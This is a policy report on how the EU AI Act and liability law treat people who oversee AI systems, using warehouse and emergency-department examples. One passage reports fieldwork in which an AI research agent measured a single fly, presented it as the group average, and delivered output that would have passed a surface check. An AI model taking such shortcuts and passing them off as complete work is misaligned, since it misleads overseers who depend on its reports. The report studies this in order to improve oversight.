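An employer should test such a screen before relying on it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring whether people detect a problem, how well they intervene, how long it takes, how much load it adds and whether the system recovers. The ParallelPilot experiment covered time and load, but it assessed interventions only through participants' own impressions. In the warehouse, the employer could put a dummy in an aisle while the supervisor is reading a rebooking, and time how long she takes to stop the carts.

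## What European law asks of the people who oversee AI

So far, the warehouse supervisor's employer has chosen whether to give her a good screen, enough authority and a manageable number of systems. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will turn part of that choice into a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. These are AI used for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI in products that already need independent safety approval, such as most diagnostic software in hospitals.

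Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organization that uses it. Both have duties that concern the overseer, but the oversight articles impose none on her personally.

### Later than planned

These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. They now start on December 2, 2027, for the listed purposes and on August 2, 2028, for products. The amendments were in force by late July, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

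Older models get a further exemption. If a provider lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A hospital could therefore buy a fracture detector in 2029 that never had to meet the oversight rules. The 2024 text set a deadline of August 2, 2030, for systems intended for public authorities, which may help in some public hospitals.

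The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main rules. The warehouse's driverless carts would probably fall under separate machinery rules, which the European Commission has to update to reflect the Act's requirements for AI systems. The provisions it must carry over do not include the article on deployers, so the employer's duties toward its supervisor would come mainly from workplace safety law.

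### What the provider has to make possible

A provider has to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| The overseer must be able to | For a tool that detects brain bleeds, this could mean |
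|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Knowing which kinds of scan it often gets wrong |
| Remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output | Practicing on cases the tool missed |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that the absence of a flag does not rule out a fracture |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Signing a report that contradicts the tool |
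| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Switching it off so that scans return to their normal order |

The provider can build human oversight measures into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, which recognizes people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

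The awareness requirement, in the second row of the table, is the weakest. A provider could try to meet it with a warning in the manual, but complacency affects even experts, and knowing about it does not give them more time to check. *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines how hard the requirement would be to enforce. It also argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, the provider of a bleed detector cannot control how many other screens the doctor is watching.

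### What the employer has to provide

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The supervisor in the first section might have needed a manager's password to change a cart's speed limit. A deployer covered by this article could hardly argue that a supervisor who needed one had the necessary authority.

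The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those workers at work. Fines for breaching these duties can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

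The Act requires much less for overseers of other AI systems. It originally required employers to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that employers now only have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level.

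The Act does not class a system as high-risk, even if it serves one of the listed purposes, when it performs only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents, and does not profile people. Overseeing five such systems could still take up more of a person's day than overseeing one high-risk system.

### Duties along the supply chain

An employer can become a provider without intending to. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that uses a general-purpose AI system for a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, takes on all the provider's duties. The original provider must then help, for example by disclosing known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. A provider also needs a written agreement with its component suppliers that sets out what information and technical access they will give.

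These duties apply only between a product's maker and the companies whose work went into it, so they do not cover the makers of two finished products that a customer uses side by side. Even if the Act's main rules covered the warehouse, Article 25 would not require the camera supplier to tell the cart supplier that its ratings often fall below 60 percent. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, says that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles the Act defines.

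### One doctor and five high-risk systems

Suppose the doctor in charge of an emergency department at night oversees five high-risk systems from five providers. Four are medical devices that flag brain bleeds, blocked arteries, fractures and signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The fifth assigns patients to staff, based partly on how fast each person has worked before. The hospital's duties begin in December 2027 for the staffing system and in August 2028 for the medical devices.

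Each system sends the doctor four requests an hour, and each request takes three minutes to check properly. One system therefore takes 12 minutes of her hour, and all five take the full 60, leaving no time for patients. Yet each provider could truthfully report that, in its tests, a doctor had plenty of time to oversee its product.

Several provisions of the Act come close to requiring somebody to notice this:

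| Provision | Who has to act | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Provider | The likely context of use, but only risks that the provider can reduce through its own system's design or information |
| Article 13, instructions | Provider | Oversight measures for its own system |
| Article 15, robustness | Provider | Errors that arise when the system interacts with people or other systems |
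| Article 26, use | Hospital | Competence, training, authority and support for overseers |
| Article 27, rights assessment | Public bodies and some private deployers | How the deployer will carry out oversight of each system used for a listed purpose |

None of them explicitly requires anyone to assess the doctor's total workload. A provider should foresee that hospitals will use its tool alongside others, because the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other AI systems. But the provider cannot know which four tools this hospital bought, whereas the hospital does, and a regulator could reasonably decide that a doctor with no time to check lacks the "necessary support". The hospital could reply that Article 26 also preserves its freedom to organize its own resources.

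Since 1990, EU workplace law has required employers to assess work at computer screens for risks that include mental stress. This comes closer in one respect, because the assessment covers the whole job rather than one product. But its purpose is to protect the doctor's health, and it could miss poor oversight, since a doctor who approved every request without reading it might feel no stress.

### What guidance and standards add

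*High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems count as high-risk. The Commission also planned to issue guidelines in 2026 on the duties of providers and deployers, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Spain's AI supervisory agency has issued a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14, based on the 2024 text.

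Technical standards may matter more in practice, because regulators presume that a provider complies with the Act if it follows an official European standard. If those standards call for testing each product with a single attentive overseer, all five hospital systems could pass and still together overload the doctor. Outsiders may have trouble learning what the standards require in time to object. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

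### Who pays for the harm

Fines go to the state, so an injured patient has to bring a separate claim for compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. The maker of a defective product has to pay for death, injury and certain damage to property or data, even if it wasn't careless. Discrimination alone is not enough for a claim under the directive, so an applicant unfairly rejected by a hiring tool has to rely on other laws.

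When two companies are liable for the same harm, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. Suppose a court found both the warehouse's camera system and its carts defective, and awarded the injured worker 100,000 euros. The worker could collect all of it from the cart supplier, which would then have to recover the camera supplier's share.

An overseer's mistake does not reduce what the maker owes the victim. If the bleed detector was defective and the doctor also overlooked the bleed, the patient can still claim full compensation from the maker. The maker may then seek a contribution from the hospital under national law. This limits how far a company can use the overseer as a moral crumple zone when someone is injured.

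The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If proof is still excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex, the claimant only has to show that a defect is likely. The court then presumes the defect unless the company proves otherwise. A similar rule covers the link between the defect and the harm.

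A court must also presume a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Once Article 14 applies, a missing stop function might be such a breach. Claimants cannot rely on Article 14 in this way for products sold before then.

Liability is harder to assign when harm comes only from the combination of systems. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider how other products that people can be expected to use with it might affect it, so they could hold the cart supplier responsible for a threshold that suits few cameras. But if all five hospital tools worked as well as anyone could expect and the doctor had too many of them, no product was defective. The patient would have to sue the hospital under national rules on negligence or medical liability.

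### The withdrawn directive and national law

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made that claim easier. In claims based on fault, if a deployer had ignored the instructions for monitoring a high-risk system, courts could have presumed that this caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Patients therefore depend on national rules, which differ, and in many countries they have to prove both that the hospital was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury.

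The Product Liability Directive also needs national laws to take effect, and member states have until December 9, 2026, to pass them. Germany's government approved its bill only in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, a patient generally cannot sue a private company under the directive itself. Courts must still interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can, and the patient may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

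Some countries have added rules on oversight itself. An Italian law of September 2025 allows AI to support diagnosis and treatment but always leaves the decision to the doctor. This gives patients some protection from automated decisions, but it also makes it easy to blame the doctor for a wrong decision, however many AI tools she was using.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee these algorithms. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some let officials overrule the algorithm, and some require that human involvement be meaningful.

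Green's first objection is that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. They follow bad advice, overrule good advice and often fail to tell the two apart, even with explanations. The second is that if oversight does not work, requiring it gives false reassurance, so agencies adopt algorithms they would otherwise have had to reject. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch it.

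Green would shift the burden to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review the case and approve or reject it. The AI Act's rights assessment is a weak version of this. A public body has to describe its oversight measures and notify the authorities, but it does not have to show that the measures work or get the public's approval.

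The argument is strongest where nobody has tested the person and the system together. The Swedish mammography trial tested them together, with good results. Green wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence, so the trial does not refute Green's argument, but it does show that the first objection does not apply to every arrangement.

### Conditions for oversight that works

Sarah Sterz and colleagues asked in 2024 what an overseer needs in order to reduce a system's risks. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they combine work from law, psychology, philosophy and computer science, and arrive at four conditions. Applied to the emergency doctor, they look like this:

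| Condition | What the doctor needs | How five systems get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Power to act | Controls that change the outcome in time | She can override each tool, but not the way one affects another |
| Access to knowledge | An understanding of the tools and of the patient | Each tool has its own limits and its own kinds of error |
| Self-control | The ability to act on her own judgment | Fatigue and interruptions push her toward quick approval |
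| Fitting intentions | A real aim of preventing harm | Targets for patients seen per hour reward her for approving |

Article 14 covers the overseer's power and knowledge fairly well for any one system. It touches on self-control only through automation bias, and a law can hardly require the right intentions. Employers can influence those intentions, though, by dropping targets that penalize careful checking.

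Sterz and colleagues also argue that an overseer who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what she does in the role. An employer that leaves its overseer too busy to know what a system is doing also weakens its own case for holding her responsible. Sterz and colleagues support these conditions with argument rather than an experiment, and they don't specify how much knowledge or self-control is enough.

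### The agent that measured one fly

The knowledge condition can fail even for experts with plenty of time. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh report on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well AI agents do ordinary research tasks. One task used video of fruit flies exposed to a small light that turned on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average across the flies.

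The agent delivered a tidy file whose numbers fell within the permitted range. When the researchers reviewed its steps, they found that it had measured a single fly and treated it as the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The agent would have passed if the team had checked only the output, and the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer with a less typical fly.

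In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right legs, which should move in opposite phase when a fly walks. This was a quick way to check whether the analysis still matched the animal's movement, but it could miss some errors. For example, some programming languages number frames from zero and others from one, and this mismatch can shift every label by a frame while the plot still looks plausible.

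Passi and Singh conclude that overseers need knowledge, observation and control before they can intervene usefully, but that builders tend to supply buttons for intervening and neglect these prerequisites. They want deployers to assign oversight only if they also provide training, authority, expertise and time, which is the only one of the four that Article 26 does not name.

The fieldwork shows in detail how errors get past a check of the output, but not how often this happens. The researchers were also unusually well placed to notice errors, since examining the agents was their job and they did it after the agents had finished, whereas the emergency doctor has three minutes per request. Passi also co-wrote the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, which makes the similar criticism that rules set out what overseers must do, with little on whether they realistically can.

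### The case for keeping the duties

If the oversight articles were repealed, a provider could sell a high-risk system that the doctor could not stop, and a hospital could put an untrained person in charge of it. Repeal would not give the doctor any more time. With the duties in place, an overseer can cite them when asking for training or more authority, and a regulator can enforce them.

The Act also avoids one of the traps Green describes. Under Article 14, oversight deals in particular with risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data. A provider must still meet these requirements if it adds a person to the process. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person takes part in its decisions, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026).

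McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that the overseer needs "a real job" and that oversight should cost a little at first and save a great deal later. The saving is plausible but unproven, and the cost may not be small. If checking the tools takes up all of the emergency doctor's time, the hospital has to hire a second doctor or switch off some of the tools.

### A legal limit on one person's workload

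The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 14, and the proposals on remote assistance for robotaxis concern one industry. But it has long limited the workload of people who screen slides for cervical cancer, and the AI Act has no comparable limit. In 1987, newspapers reported that overworked laboratory staff were missing cancers. Congress tightened the law the next year, and federal regulations now limit each screener to 100 slides in 24 hours.

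The limit applies to the total number of slides a screener examines across every laboratory where she works. She must spread the full 100 over at least eight hours, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. The regulations describe the limit as an absolute maximum, not a target. A supervisor must also set an individual limit for each screener, based on her performance, and review it at least every six months.

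The rule also covers machines that scan a slide and select the areas a person should examine. A slide counts as half a slide toward the screener's daily allowance if she looks only at those areas, and as one and a half if she then examines the whole slide. A false alarm from the machine therefore uses up part of her allowance, which gives the laboratory a reason to care how many false alarms the machine produces.

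Slides are easier to count than requests from five AI systems, because some requests take ten seconds and others ten minutes. A hospital could count minutes instead, as refinery engineers did when they estimated how long a proper response to an alarm takes. European regulators could ask for that calculation without amending the Act if they treated sufficient time for checking as part of the "necessary support" in Article 26.
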